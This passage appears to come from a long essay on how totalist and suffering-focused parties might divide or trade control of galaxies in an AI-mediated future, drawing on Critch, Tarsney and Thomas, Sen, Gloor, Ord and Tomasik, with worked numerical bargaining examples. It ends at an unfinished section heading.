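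A theorem associated with the economist John Harsanyi covers parties who share the same beliefs. Roughly, if an AI's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, then it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed. Andrew Critch showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this changes when the parties' beliefs differ. If each party judges policies by its own beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes. Desai, Critch and Russell developed the result in 2018 and studied a simple AI of this kind in a small simulated environment. After each observation, the rule is

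new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to that observation.

Suppose the totalists and the suffering-focused party start with equal weights and agree to build a trial settlement. The totalists think there is a 90 per cent chance of a good result, in which at most one inhabitant in fifty is miserable. The suffering-focused party puts the chance at 30 per cent. If the result is good, the weights shift to the ratio 0.9 to 0.3, which gives the totalists 75 per cent and the suffering-focused party 25 per cent. If it is bad, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, and the suffering-focused party has 87.5 per cent. Both sides like this arrangement in advance because each trusts its own forecast, and so expects to end up with about 69 per cent of the weight on average.

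As before, it matters how the parties use these weights. If each has linear preferences and cares only about how much it controls, an AI that maximises the weighted sum gives everything to whichever side predicted better. The totalists think they have a 90 per cent chance of getting the universe, and the suffering-focused party thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, so both prefer this to a guaranteed half. If the parties want the resources to follow the weights, so that 75 per cent of the weight brings 75 per cent of the galaxies, they need utilities that increase with the logarithm of their shares, as in the product formula.

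The bet has some appeal in this dispute because control tends to pass to each side in the circumstances where its plan does most good or least harm. Totalists lose control after a bad result, but they lose less than it seems, because they would not want to fill galaxies with people who had turned out to be miserable. After a good result, a moderate suffering-focused party has less to fear from a crowded galaxy. The strictest suffering-focused parties would disagree, because even one miserable person in fifty means immense suffering in a large enough population.

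Such a policy has serious weaknesses as a way of settling moral disagreement. Someone may be right that suffering deserves extra weight but wrong about how well future societies will prevent it. If both sides treat the trials as independent, three good ones in a row would leave the totalists with about 96 per cent of the weight, and the opposing moral view would lose nearly all its influence because its holders were poor forecasters. The side that runs the trial could also make it unusually pleasant. And the parties may disagree about whether an inhabitant's life counts as miserable, in which case the result depends on the moral judgements the trial was supposed to leave aside.

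Bets of this kind depend on the parties still holding different beliefs after hearing each other's reasons. Tomasik thinks very rational agents would mostly end up with the same beliefs, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence, though people who disagree about what counts as a good reason may never get that far. If the parties came to share beliefs before signing, their weights would stay fixed. The trial settlement would then help them decide what to build, and neither side would lose its share because of the result.

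## What a share is worth on each population view

The bargaining formulas described so far measure each party's success by the resources it controls. That works for a party that cares only about its own holdings, but a party with a population view cares about the whole universe, including the parts others control. A strict suffering-focused party could get every galaxy it asked for and still think the universe had turned out terribly because of what others did with theirs.

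A share's worth therefore depends on what its holder would do with it and what someone else would have done instead. Suppose a totalist acquires a galaxy and carries out the crowded plan from the earlier example. If the galaxy would otherwise have stayed empty, the totalist has gained 400 trillion units. If another totalist would have carried out the same plan, the gain is zero. Totalists therefore have no moral reason to compete with each other for galaxies unless they disagree about how to use them.

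### Views that add up share by share

On some views, a holder can decide how to use a share without knowing what happens elsewhere. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) call these views separable. Let *X* and *Y* be two populations that a holder could create, and let *Z* be everyone who will exist elsewhere whichever one the holder creates. A view is separable if *X* and *Z* together are better than *Y* and *Z* together exactly when *X* alone is better than *Y* alone.

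Suppose holder A creates 1,000 people at welfare 5, holder B creates 10 people at welfare 100, and nobody else ever exists. The table applies three formulas from the introductory survey *Population Ethics* and one for the strict suffering-focused view. *N* is the number of people, *Q* is their average welfare and *S* is total suffering, which is zero if nobody in either share ever suffers. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above a set level, here 10.

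| View | Value of a population | A's share alone | B's share alone | Both shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | *N* × *Q* | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Critical level of 10 | *N* × (*Q* − 10) | −5,000 | 900 | −4,100 |
| Strict suffering-focused view | −*S* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average view | *Q* | 5 | 100 | about 5.9 |

On every view except the average view, the combined value of the two shares is the sum of their separate values. If B is a totalist, B's ten people add 1,000 units whatever A does.

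The strict suffering-focused view is also separable, but the most value its holders can get from a share is zero, by leaving it empty. Controlling a galaxy helps them only by keeping it from someone who would have allowed suffering there. Taking it prevents 50 trillion units of suffering if the other owner would have been a totalist with the crowded plan, and none if that owner would have left it as bare rock. Tomasik thinks people with this view would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts.

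A strict suffering-focused party might even do better with no share at all. Suppose there are ten galaxies. If the party gets five and totalists crowd the other five, with one person in ten miserable, the total suffering is 250 trillion units. If totalists get all ten but must limit misery to one person in a hundred, the total is 50 trillion. The suffering-focused party should therefore prefer a binding limit on suffering in other people's shares over getting half of the universe for itself, and might give up galaxies in exchange for such a limit.

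Critical-level views create a similar interest in other people's shares, even when nobody suffers. Philosophers proposed these views partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since a huge number of barely good lives can't add up to a great outcome if each counts as a loss. In the table, A's thousand people have lives worth living, yet a believer in a critical level of 10 would rather A had created nobody. That person would even prefer that A create ten people at −50 instead of the thousand, because this counts as a loss of 600 rather than 5,000. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

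A critical-range view avoids that result by treating lives between two levels, say 0 and 10, as neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as an empty world. The view is more attractive in some ways, but it makes bargaining harder. Someone who can't compare A's share with an empty one can't say how much they would give A to change it, and an AI that maximises a sum or a product of utilities has no number to use.

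### The average view

If B believes in the average view, B's share is disappointing. B's ten very happy people raise the overall average only from 5 to (1,000 × 5 + 10 × 100)/1,010, or about 5.9. Even if B controls half of all resources, B's people make up only about 1 per cent of the population, and their influence on the average depends on their numbers.

B could do better by creating more people at lower welfare. Suppose the same resources could support 100 people at 60. In an otherwise empty universe, B would choose the ten people, because an average of 100 is better than an average of 60. With A's thousand people in existence, the hundred would bring the average up to 10, so B should create them instead. Even nine existing people at welfare 5 would be enough to change B's choice, since the hundred would then give an average of about 55.5 and the ten an average of 55.

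Tarsney and Thomas prove that this pattern is general. When the population elsewhere is large enough, the average view ranks a holder's options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level equal to the average welfare elsewhere. In the example that level is 5, so the ten people count for 10 × 95 = 950 and the hundred count for 100 × 55 = 5,500. The same holds for variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows.

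Counting past lives changes which of the three plans for the galaxy the average view favours. It favoured the select plan when only the ten billion existing people counted, but the average of everyone who ever lives also includes the dead, and perhaps animals. Tarsney and Thomas make a cautious estimate that counts only mammals and gives each less weight than a human because it has fewer cortical neurons and a shorter life. Past mammals still count as much as about 23 trillion people. If their average welfare was zero, the crowded plan raises the overall average from about 0.03 to about 12, while the select plan barely changes it. The average view then ranks the plans crowded, select, empty, as a totalist does.

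Someone who holds the average view may therefore want galaxies almost as much as a totalist does. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the change with a choice between raising the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 1.5 and making it more likely that a future population of 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 will exist. If there is nobody else to count, someone with the average view should choose the second option only if it raises the future population's chance of existing by at least 25 percentage points. If 10¹³ other people have lived at welfare zero, the required increase is about a hundredth of a percentage point. If 10²⁰ have, it falls to a few millionths of a percentage point, almost exactly what a critical-level view would imply.

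A believer could decide to count only future people, but the value of a share would still depend on the other shares, because the other holders' populations are also in the future. The believer would also depend on other people's choices in strange ways. B would rather A created ten people at welfare −50 than a thousand at welfare 5, because the overall average would be 25 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that people with such views may be open to a new form of manipulation. In the earlier example, a totalist could create nine people at welfare 5 to get B to create a hundred people instead of ten.

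### Holders who need little

A person-affecting view seems much easier to satisfy. Tomasik notes that ensuring the survival of people now on Earth should take very few resources on a cosmic scale. *Stratified Utopia*, the essay that proposes arranging different societies in shells around Earth, informally tests whether ordinary wishes are satiable by imagining the news that the universe is ten times larger than expected. The author finds that this news makes no difference to the part of a person that enjoys weekend parties, but admits that such introspection may be unreliable, because people think about the universe in the abstract and about parties in detail.

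Another, more direct reason for doubt comes from *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, which argues that resources ultimately buy years of life. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live, or run a digital mind, for roughly a thousand times as long. Someone who thinks each extra year is worth as much as the last has linear preferences even if they care only about people alive today. Many people would presumably find the ten-billionth year less valuable than the first, but nobody has lived long enough to find out.

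On the usual asymmetric version of the person-affecting view, creating miserable people is bad wherever they live. A party with this view could therefore need only a small region for itself, be completely satisfied with it, and still strongly oppose what totalists do with their shares.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* raises a related problem for people with satiable, common-sense views. Suppose there are 10²² stars within reach, and let *g* and *b* be the amounts of good and bad in the universe, measured in star systems. One way to put an upper limit on value is to treat good and bad separately:

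*g*/(*g* + 1) − *b*/(*b* + 1).

This formula is only an illustration. A single good star system is worth 0.5, halfway to the best possible outcome. If all the others are good too, the value is almost 1. But if one of the 10²² systems is bad, the value falls to slightly below 0.5, and if one in ten is bad, it falls almost to zero, about the same as an empty universe. A person with this view could have a perfect society in the Milky Way and still judge the universe to be worth almost nothing because of misery in distant galaxies. If their view sets no lower limit on value, they would judge the same universe to be far worse than an empty one.

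The alternative is to subtract bad from good before applying the limit, so that value is (*g* − *b*)/(*g* − *b* + 1) whenever there is more good than bad. A universe with one bad system in ten is then almost perfect. Forethought finds this version less natural because tiny changes in the universe can change its value greatly. If a million good galaxies exactly balance a million bad ones, the value is zero, and adding one good star system raises it to 0.5.

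These calculations weaken the case for the appealing split in which most people take the Milky Way and totalists take everything else. Both sides still do well if the majority judges only its own region, or if totalists create almost no misery. Many ordinary people probably care mainly about their own region, but they have never had to decide how much a trillion miserable strangers in another galaxy should matter.

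### Preferring a gamble to a share

Some parties, such as Tomasik's agents who value a happy brain by the square of its size, value a share of the resources at less than its proportion of the whole. If a fraction *x* of all resources is worth *x*² of the whole to a party, it will give up a chance *p* of getting everything only for a guaranteed share of at least the square root of *p*. It would need about 71 per cent to give up an even chance, and about 45 per cent to give up a 20 per cent chance. Two such parties with even chances would each insist on about 71 per cent, so no division could satisfy both.

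An AI could accommodate people with increasing returns by offering a lottery. Suppose that one such person, who values a share at its square, and a totalist each hold 30 per cent of the resources and agree to toss a coin for the combined 60 per cent. The totalist's expected share is still 30 per cent, so the totalist loses nothing in expectation. The other person's expected value doubles, from 0.09 to 0.18. The lottery won't work for people with satiable preferences, who would be foolish to risk a secure share on a coin toss.

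Forethought considers such views very implausible. Physics also limits how far they can apply, because a signal would take 100,000 years to cross a single brain as wide as the Milky Way. If larger brains stop being better beyond some much smaller size, the best use of a share is to make many brains of that size, and the party's preferences become roughly linear in resources.

### Sen's theorem for two holders

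If holders care about each other's shares, giving each of them full control can lead to results that all of them dislike. The economist Amartya Sen proved a theorem about this kind of conflict in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He set three requirements for a rule that ranks outcomes for a group. The rule should work whatever the members' preferences are. It should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers the first. And it should give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each, such as two that differ only in a private matter. Any rule that meets all three requirements will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle, so that each outcome in the circle is worse than another.

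Suppose a totalist and a suffering-focused party each control a galaxy, and they have the materials for one large settlement, in which a few inhabitants will be miserable. The suffering-focused party would most like nobody to build it. If somebody must, that party would want the settlement in its own galaxy, where it could supervise and help miserable inhabitants quickly. The totalist also thinks this supervision would be good for the inhabitants, so it would most like the settlement to be in the suffering-focused party's galaxy, but it would rather build the settlement in its own galaxy than not at all.

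| Preference | Totalist | Suffering-focused party |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Settlement in the suffering-focused party's galaxy | No settlement |
| Middle | Settlement in the totalist's galaxy | Settlement in the suffering-focused party's galaxy |
| Worst | No settlement | Settlement in the totalist's galaxy |

The suffering-focused party has the right to leave its own galaxy empty, so having no settlement ranks above having one there. The totalist has the right to build in its own galaxy, so having a settlement there ranks above having none. But both parties prefer a settlement in the suffering-focused party's galaxy to one in the totalist's, which makes the ranking circular. If each party does as it likes with its own galaxy, the totalist builds in its own, even though both would have preferred the settlement to be in the suffering-focused party's galaxy.

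An AI therefore can't promise every holder complete control over a share and also promise never to pass over an outcome that everyone prefers. The two parties could avoid this conflict with a contract in which the totalist leaves one galaxy empty and the suffering-focused party hosts the settlement in the other. But both would have a reason to break it. Once the totalist's materials were gone, the suffering-focused party would want to close the settlement, and the totalist would be tempted to start another at home.

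The theorem depends on people having strong preferences about each other's affairs. Sen suggested that individual liberty may rest less on rules for collective choice than on people's willingness to respect each other's personal choices. Gloor's minimal morality requires much the same willingness. We can more easily expect people to respect what a neighbour reads, which was Sen's own example, than a neighbour's decision to create a trillion people, because those people will also be affected and have no vote.

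### When one ideal is another's disaster

One reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. One person may see wild nature as an enormous amount of suffering, while another would find life in a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. The reader thought these two people could not compromise and that any future would badly disappoint somebody.

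*Stratified Utopia* replies that the proposal needs only the values people actually have to be compatible, not every set of values one could invent. People who want to abolish suffering in nature usually care about quantity and the distant future, so they should care much more about what happens in billions of distant galaxies than about one planet's forests, and could leave Earth to those who love it. The paper has no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering should exist on Earth, but considers such people rare.

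This is a good reply to the dispute about nature on Earth, but it does nothing to settle the conflict between totalists and suffering-focused parties over distant galaxies. The essay's principle is that nobody should have to mourn the loss of something in the best future, but a strict suffering-focused party would mourn every crowded galaxy. The author gives only a 45 per cent chance that people with ordinary values and people with more unusual ones will still want different resources when the division takes place.

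### Limits on every share

Exclusive control of one share can't protect people from what they most dislike in other shares, so several proposals include rules that would bind every holder. Forethought suggests a short universal code that would require holders to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. The *AI 2040* scenario has rules against slavery and torture. Such rules would need effective policing, but even deciding what they should be is difficult.

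Most parties could accept a ban on torture. Totalists would give up very little, because torture lowers total welfare and they would rarely have a use for it. Critical-level parties, suffering-focused parties and people with asymmetric person-affecting views would support the ban. A consistent believer in the average view might object in the unusual cases where adding miserable people raises the average.

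A torture ban would not address most of the suffering-focused party's concerns. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that people inflict intentionally from suffering that is a side effect of large projects or results from natural processes. Torture is intentional, but the trillion miserable people in the crowded galaxy are a side effect of the totalist's plan, and the animals in a deep ecologist's galaxy suffer from natural processes.

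A ban on all suffering would cover these cases, but hardly anyone else could accept it. It would rule out wild ecosystems and probably anything like a human life, including the select plan's people at +95. A critical-level party could also ask for a ban on barely good lives. Totalists would refuse, since many such lives might produce the greatest total their resources allow.

Forethought's rule against astronomical suffering is a compromise, but someone would have to set the threshold and decide whether it applies to each share or to the total. If it applied to each share, a trillion miserable people in one galaxy might be permissible. If all 20 billion reachable galaxies had that many, there would be 2 × 10²² miserable people, and no holder would have broken the rule. Limiting the total would require giving each holder a quota, as governments do with pollution permits. Totalists would then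 compete for quotas as well as galaxies.

Forethought favours a short code because a long one, if it were hard to change, could prevent moral progress. A code could also ban something wonderful. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this risk to present laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which on a hedonist view may forbid some of the best experiences money can buy. Dostoevsky wrote that his epilepsy brought moments of happiness worth years of ordinary life. A rule against creating minds with such an illness would prevent those moments as well as the seizures. This risk matters most to parties with linear preferences. If the best use of matter is many times better than the next best, a totalist could lose most of the value of a share to a rule that forbids only that one use.

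### Gloor's principles for creating minds

Gloor suggests some limits that concern the relation between creators and the minds they create. Other things being equal, it is objectionable to create

- minds that regret existing,
- minds whose interests their creator satisfies only partly, when the creator could easily have given them better circumstances, and
- minds that live in constant misery but strongly prefer existing to not existing.

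Without the last of these principles, a holder could create miserable workers and design them to be grateful for their lives. Gloor leaves out a duty to create happy minds because it would take up everything a person had to give and so would belong to ambitious morality. A totalist would consider this omission a serious mistake, but could still accept the three principles as limits on other holders.

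Whether totalists could accept them for their own shares depends on the interpretation. One person in ten in the crowded galaxy has a welfare of −50, and many of these people would presumably regret existing. If the principle applies to actual lives, it forbids the plan. But Gloor also says that ordinary parents are free to have as many children as possible so long as the children are happy in expectation. Each inhabitant of the crowded galaxy has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, so the plan is acceptable by that standard. Suffering-focused parties would insist on judging actual lives, and totalists on judging expectations.

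The principle about better circumstances has a similar ambiguity, in the word "easily". The happy inhabitants live at +50, and their creator could have made fewer people and given each more. A totalist would answer that the creator could not easily have done this, since it would have meant giving up most of the total welfare. If "easily" means without much sacrifice of the creator's own aims, the principle mainly forbids neglect and carelessness. If it means only that the creator had the resources, the principle forbids large populations whenever smaller ones could be happier, which few totalists would accept.

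### What counts as suffering

All these limits require some way to recognise suffering. The *AI 2040* supplement acknowledges that defining the bounds of its rules might take considerable reflection by a superintelligent AI. The unsolved problems it mentions include what makes an experience negative and whether to make exceptions for bad experiences that are necessary for a very good life. A marathon runner's pain seems like a reasonable exception, but someone could use the same reasoning to excuse years of misery that led to a great work of art.

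It will be even harder to decide which things can suffer. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a learning method that is very effective but makes them suffer. Other parties might run vast numbers of similar computations for science or entertainment without considering them minds. To a suffering-focused party, these computations could matter more than anything that happens to recognisable people. A definition of suffering that covers only humans and animals would miss them, while one that covers every computation that somewhat resembles pain could prohibit much of a technological civilisation.

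A critic of *AI 2040* asked why people who have an AI wise enough to define suffering should not ask it to solve the rest of ethics before they divide the universe. AI Futures Project largely agreed that people should use a wise enough AI this way, though making an AI that wise may be very difficult. Even with a good definition of suffering, totalists and suffering-focused parties could agree about which minds were suffering and how badly, but still disagree about how much happiness, if any, could make up for it.

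## Trade between totalists and suffering-focused parties

A suffering-focused party can reduce suffering in other people's shares through a universal rule, or by giving the holders something in return for running their shares differently. A strict suffering-focused party has no use for its galaxies, so it can offer them to totalists, who can use them.

### Ord's theory of moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul still thinks that animals don't matter morally, but by changing his diet he gets several hundred dollars a year to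 a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

People with directly opposed aims can also trade, as long as they both value something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, the two donations together are worth only a net $500 to their side. Each should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

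Ord calls a trade pure when both parties think the result is morally better. Other moral trades are mixed, for example when someone pays a stranger to give up meat and the stranger only wants the money. A deal about galaxies between a totalist and a suffering-focused party would be pure.

The parties will freely agree only to a deal that both prefer to no deal. Sometimes no simple option qualifies. Two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects might achieve much more together, yet each may think that joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. They could toss a coin, or they could choose one project and have its owner redirect some charitable donations to the other person's favourite cause. A galaxy could serve as a similar side payment between totalists and suffering-focused parties.

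Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each party needs to know that the other is keeping the bargain, which is harder than in ordinary trade because Victoria is not present at most of Paul's meals. They can check on each other from time to time and end the deal if someone cheats. They can also deposit money in escrow with a third party, and anyone caught cheating loses their deposit. If the deposit is large enough, this works even if most cheating goes undetected.

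The parties also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, meaning confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway. A contract can't solve this problem, and Paul may not know what he would have done. The problem gets harder as the deal goes on, so Ord thinks it is smallest in deals that last a year or so between friends or people of known good character. A deal about galaxies would last much longer, and the parties would not know each other this well.

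Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are especially hard to trust. As Ord points out, most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal when doing so has better results and nobody can punish them or damage their reputation. Totalists and strict suffering-focused parties often reason this way, so either would be safer dealing with someone who has a rigid rule against breaking promises.

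### Tomasik's proposal

Tomasik applies the idea of trade to computing. Many parties might want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", parts of the computation that suffer. To a suffering-focused party, these are like pollution from a factory. The economist Ronald Coase showed that people who dislike pollution can sometimes pay the polluter to reduce it, and that both sides gain if the reduction is worth more to those people than it costs the polluter. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians, who aim to minimise suffering, could give other parties stars and planets that they would otherwise have controlled themselves. In return, the other parties would use algorithms that don't suffer, even if these cost slightly more to run.

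Conservationists have made similar deals on Earth. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since then.

A deal can restrict a painful method without banning it. In Tomasik's example, a robotics company agrees with robot welfare campaigners to use its painful training algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the algorithm for its most important uses, and far fewer robots suffer.

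Coase argued that if bargaining is easy, the parties reach an efficient result whoever has the legal right, and the law mainly determines who pays whom. The starting rule matters much more when one party cares only about suffering than it does in an ordinary pollution dispute. If resource holders have a right to cause suffering, that party can pay them not to. But if they need its permission, a totalist has almost nothing to offer, because no number of galaxies would make up for extra suffering. The totalist could only offer to prevent a greater amount of suffering elsewhere, perhaps among wild animals. If there were none to prevent, any galaxy that couldn't be settled without suffering would stay empty.

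### Fifty galaxies each

An invented example shows how much the two sides could gain. A totalist and a strict suffering-focused party hold 50 galaxies each. The suffering-focused party leaves its galaxies empty. The totalist can run a galaxy in three ways and values each galaxy at its happiness minus its suffering.

| Design | Happiness | Suffering | Value to the totalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 2 | 98 |
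| Careful | 95 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| Strict | 80 | 0.02 | 79.98 |

Without a trade, the totalist uses the standard design everywhere and scores 50 × 98 = 4,900, and total suffering is 100. If the totalist switched all 50 galaxies to the careful design, suffering would fall to 10, but its score would fall by 160 to 4,740. Each extra galaxy with the careful design would add 94.8 to its score, so receiving about 1.7 galaxies (160/94.8) from the other side would offset the loss, and receiving more would leave the totalist better off.

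The suffering-focused party would be willing to give up much more. Even if it cedes all 50 of its galaxies, total suffering falls from 100 to 20, and the totalist's score rises to 9,480.

| Deal | Galaxies ceded | Totalist's score | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 4,900 | 100 |
| Careful design, lowest payment | 1.7 | 4,900 | 10.3 |
| Careful design, everything ceded | 50 | 9,480 | 20 |
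| Strict design, lowest payment | 11.3 | 4,900 | 1.2 |
| Strict design, everything ceded | 50 | 7,998 | 2 |

To see when such a deal is possible, let *v* and *s* be the totalist's value and the suffering in a galaxy under the old design, and *v*′ and *s*′ the same quantities under the new one. Suppose the totalist ends up with *n* galaxies and uses the new design in all of them. The totalist gains if *n* is greater than 50*v*/*v*′, and the suffering-focused party gains if *n* is less than 50*s*/*s*′. Some *n* satisfies both conditions only if

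*s*′/*v*′ < *s*/*v*,

which means that the new design must cause less suffering for each unit of value to the totalist. The careful design easily passes, with about a tenth as much suffering per unit as the standard one.

There are only 100 galaxies, so the new design must also keep more than half of the old value per galaxy. Otherwise the totalist would not gain from converting all its own galaxies, even if it received all 50 of the other party's. A deal to convert only some of them might still work. If the only gentle design were worth 40 per galaxy, with 0.02 of suffering, the totalist could take all 50 ceded galaxies, convert 34 of its own and still gain slightly. Total suffering would fall to about 34.

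A totalist should have to give up fairly little for the first reductions in suffering. Totalists already prevent suffering whenever doing so raises total welfare, and stop when preventing more would lower it. If designs vary smoothly, a small step beyond that point lowers total welfare by almost nothing, while the suffering-focused party gets the full benefit. But nobody knows how fast the loss grows after that, so real designs might be much less favourable than those in the example.

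### Bargaining over strictness

The strict design complicates the bargain because the suffering-focused party would prefer it, while the totalist would prefer the careful design. The next table shows how much the totalist gives up to reduce suffering in one galaxy at each step.

| Change | Cost to the totalist | Suffering prevented | Cost per unit prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to careful | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
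| Careful to strict | 14.82 | 0.18 | 82 |
| Strict to empty | 79.98 | 0.02 | 3,999 |

Leaving a galaxy empty loses far more totalist value per unit of suffering prevented than any other option. The parties can therefore improve on a deal that leaves some galaxies empty and uses the careful design in the rest. For example, about 84 careful galaxies and 16 empty ones give the totalist roughly 8,000 points, with 17 units of suffering. A hundred strict galaxies give the totalist about the same score with only 2 units of suffering.

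The suffering-focused party should therefore offer all its galaxies and bargain over how the totalist runs them. If *k* of the 100 galaxies are careful and the rest are strict, the totalist scores 7,998 + 14.82*k* and total suffering is 2 + 0.18*k*. Any *k* from 0 to 100 is better for both sides than no deal, but the totalist wants *k* to be 100 and the suffering-focused party wants it to be 0.

Nash's solution gives every galaxy the careful design. With *k* at 100, this already prevents 80 of the original 100 units of suffering. Making every galaxy strict would raise the suffering-focused party's gain by less than a quarter, from 80 to 98, but would cut the totalist's gain by almost a third, from 4,580 to 3,098. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which requires proportional gains, is better for the suffering-focused party. It makes about 32 galaxies strict, for a score of about 9,000 and about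 14 units of suffering.

If one side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the result would be much more lopsided. The suffering-focused party would demand the strict design and cede just over 11.3 galaxies, which would leave the totalist barely better off and produce only 1.2 units of suffering. The totalist would demand every galaxy, run 44 in the standard way and 56 carefully, and score about 9,621. Suffering would then be 99.2, and the suffering-focused party would have given up half the universe for almost no gain. Ord warns that much of the possible gain can be lost in negotiation, and the wide range between these outcomes gives the two sides a lot to negotiate over.

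### If the suffering-focused party values happiness

Many suffering-focused views give happiness some weight. If *w* is again the happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, a party with such a view values a standard galaxy at 100 − 2*w*, a careful one at 95 − 0.2*w*, a strict one at 80 − 0.02*w* and an empty one at zero. Both the best use of its own galaxies and what it can sell depend on *w*.

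| Value of *w* | How the party runs its own galaxies | Possible trade with the totalist |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.8 | Standard | None needed, since they agree |
| 2.8 to 83 | Careful | None using galaxies alone |
| 83 to 4,000 | Strict | It relaxes its own design if the totalist tightens its own |
| Above 4,000 | Empty | It cedes galaxies, as in the original example |

A party with *w* at 10 fills its own 50 galaxies using the careful design. The totalist already counts the happiness of the people there, so it gains nothing by taking over one of these galaxies if it has to keep the careful design. Every galaxy will be full either way, and the two sides disagree only about which design to use. Switching a galaxy from standard to careful helps the suffering-focused party and hurts the totalist, so they would need to find something else to trade.

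With *w* at 1,000, a different deal becomes possible. The suffering-focused party runs its own galaxies strictly, so total suffering without a trade is 101. If it switches one of them from strict to careful, the totalist gains 14.82, which is enough to offset its loss from making four of its own standard galaxies careful. If the suffering-focused party switched 11 galaxies, the totalist could make all 50 of its own careful without losing overall, and total suffering would fall to about 13.

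The original trade works because the suffering-focused party has empty galaxies to sell. A party closer to totalism has less to offer a totalist, so trade can shrink as the parties' views converge. Most people would probably not take part. Someone with a *w* of 3, close to the average answer in Caviola and colleagues' first experiment, values a standard galaxy at 94 and a careful one at 94.4, so they would hardly care which design the totalist used.

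### Complicity and extreme suffering

Some people would refuse the trade even if it greatly reduced suffering. Ord discusses side constraints, moral rules that forbid an act even when it would have good results. A party might think it wrong to hand over a galaxy knowing that people will suffer there. If it cedes all 50 galaxies for careful use, half of the remaining 20 units of suffering will occur in galaxies it gave away.

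The suffering-focused party could ask the totalist to put only minds that never suffer in the ceded galaxies. If this design yields 40 units of happiness per galaxy, four ceded galaxies would cover the totalist's loss of 160 from running its original 50 carefully. If the suffering-focused party ceded all 50 of its galaxies, the totalist would score 6,740 and total suffering would be 10, none of it in the ceded galaxies. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to rewarding a person for causing less suffering, but Ord thinks such people would probably see some value in a trade. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer presumably also cares somewhat whether other people make animals suffer.

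Suffering-focused people can be willing to compromise. Tomasik, for example, has serious reservations about colonising space but would let others do it because they care about it so much, and hopes that they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

The view that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering does not by itself change the example, since the strict party already gives happiness no weight. The result changes if the party also thinks that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. Suppose every standard and careful galaxy contains 0.05 units of extreme suffering, and the careful design reduces only the milder kinds. Extreme suffering then rises from 2.5 units before the trade to 5 if the totalist fills all 100 galaxies carefully. On this view the trade makes things worse, and so would ceding even 1.7 galaxies. But if the strict design eliminated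 extreme suffering, the party would gladly give up all its galaxies for it. The contract would have to specify which experiences to prevent, because a limit on total suffering could still allow the ones that matter most to the buyer.

Someone could also believe that any extreme suffering makes the universe as bad as it can be. That person would gain nothing from a partial reduction and would give up resources only for complete elimination, which a totalist could hardly guarantee across 100 galaxies.

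### Paying for what would have happened anyway

The risk Ord describes as a lack of counterfactual trust could do great harm here. Suppose the suffering-focused party cedes all its galaxies for careful use, but the totalist would soon have adopted the careful design anyway, perhaps because someone would have found a way to run it with fewer resources. The party has then given up 50 galaxies for a deal that doubles the suffering in the universe, from the 10 there would have been without it to 20. The totalist also has a reason to exaggerate how much suffering it plans to cause.

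The suffering-focused party can greatly reduce this risk by ceding little. If it cedes only 1.7 galaxies and the totalist would have been careful anyway, suffering rises from 10 to 10.3. A cautious party might therefore offer the totalist just enough to make the switch worthwhile, even though the totalist would then miss out on most of its possible gain.

Cheating after the deal is a problem even if both sides were honest about their plans. A totalist who controls all 100 galaxies and secretly returns to the standard design gains 320 points. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a deposit forfeited on discovery must be worth more than 3,200 points to deter this. A third party would have to hold that deposit, which is equivalent to about 34 careful galaxies.

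Third parties could also have reason to object to the trade itself, since a moral trade can, as Ord notes, make the world worse by their standards. In the example, people who care about untouched wilderness would lose 50 empty galaxies. A critical-level party would also have reason to object if the new inhabitants' lives fell below its critical level. Ord expects trades to help outsiders' moral aims at least as often as they harm them, provided people of all views take part. That seems less likely if only two parties control everything.

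### Hybrid goods and the limit on gains

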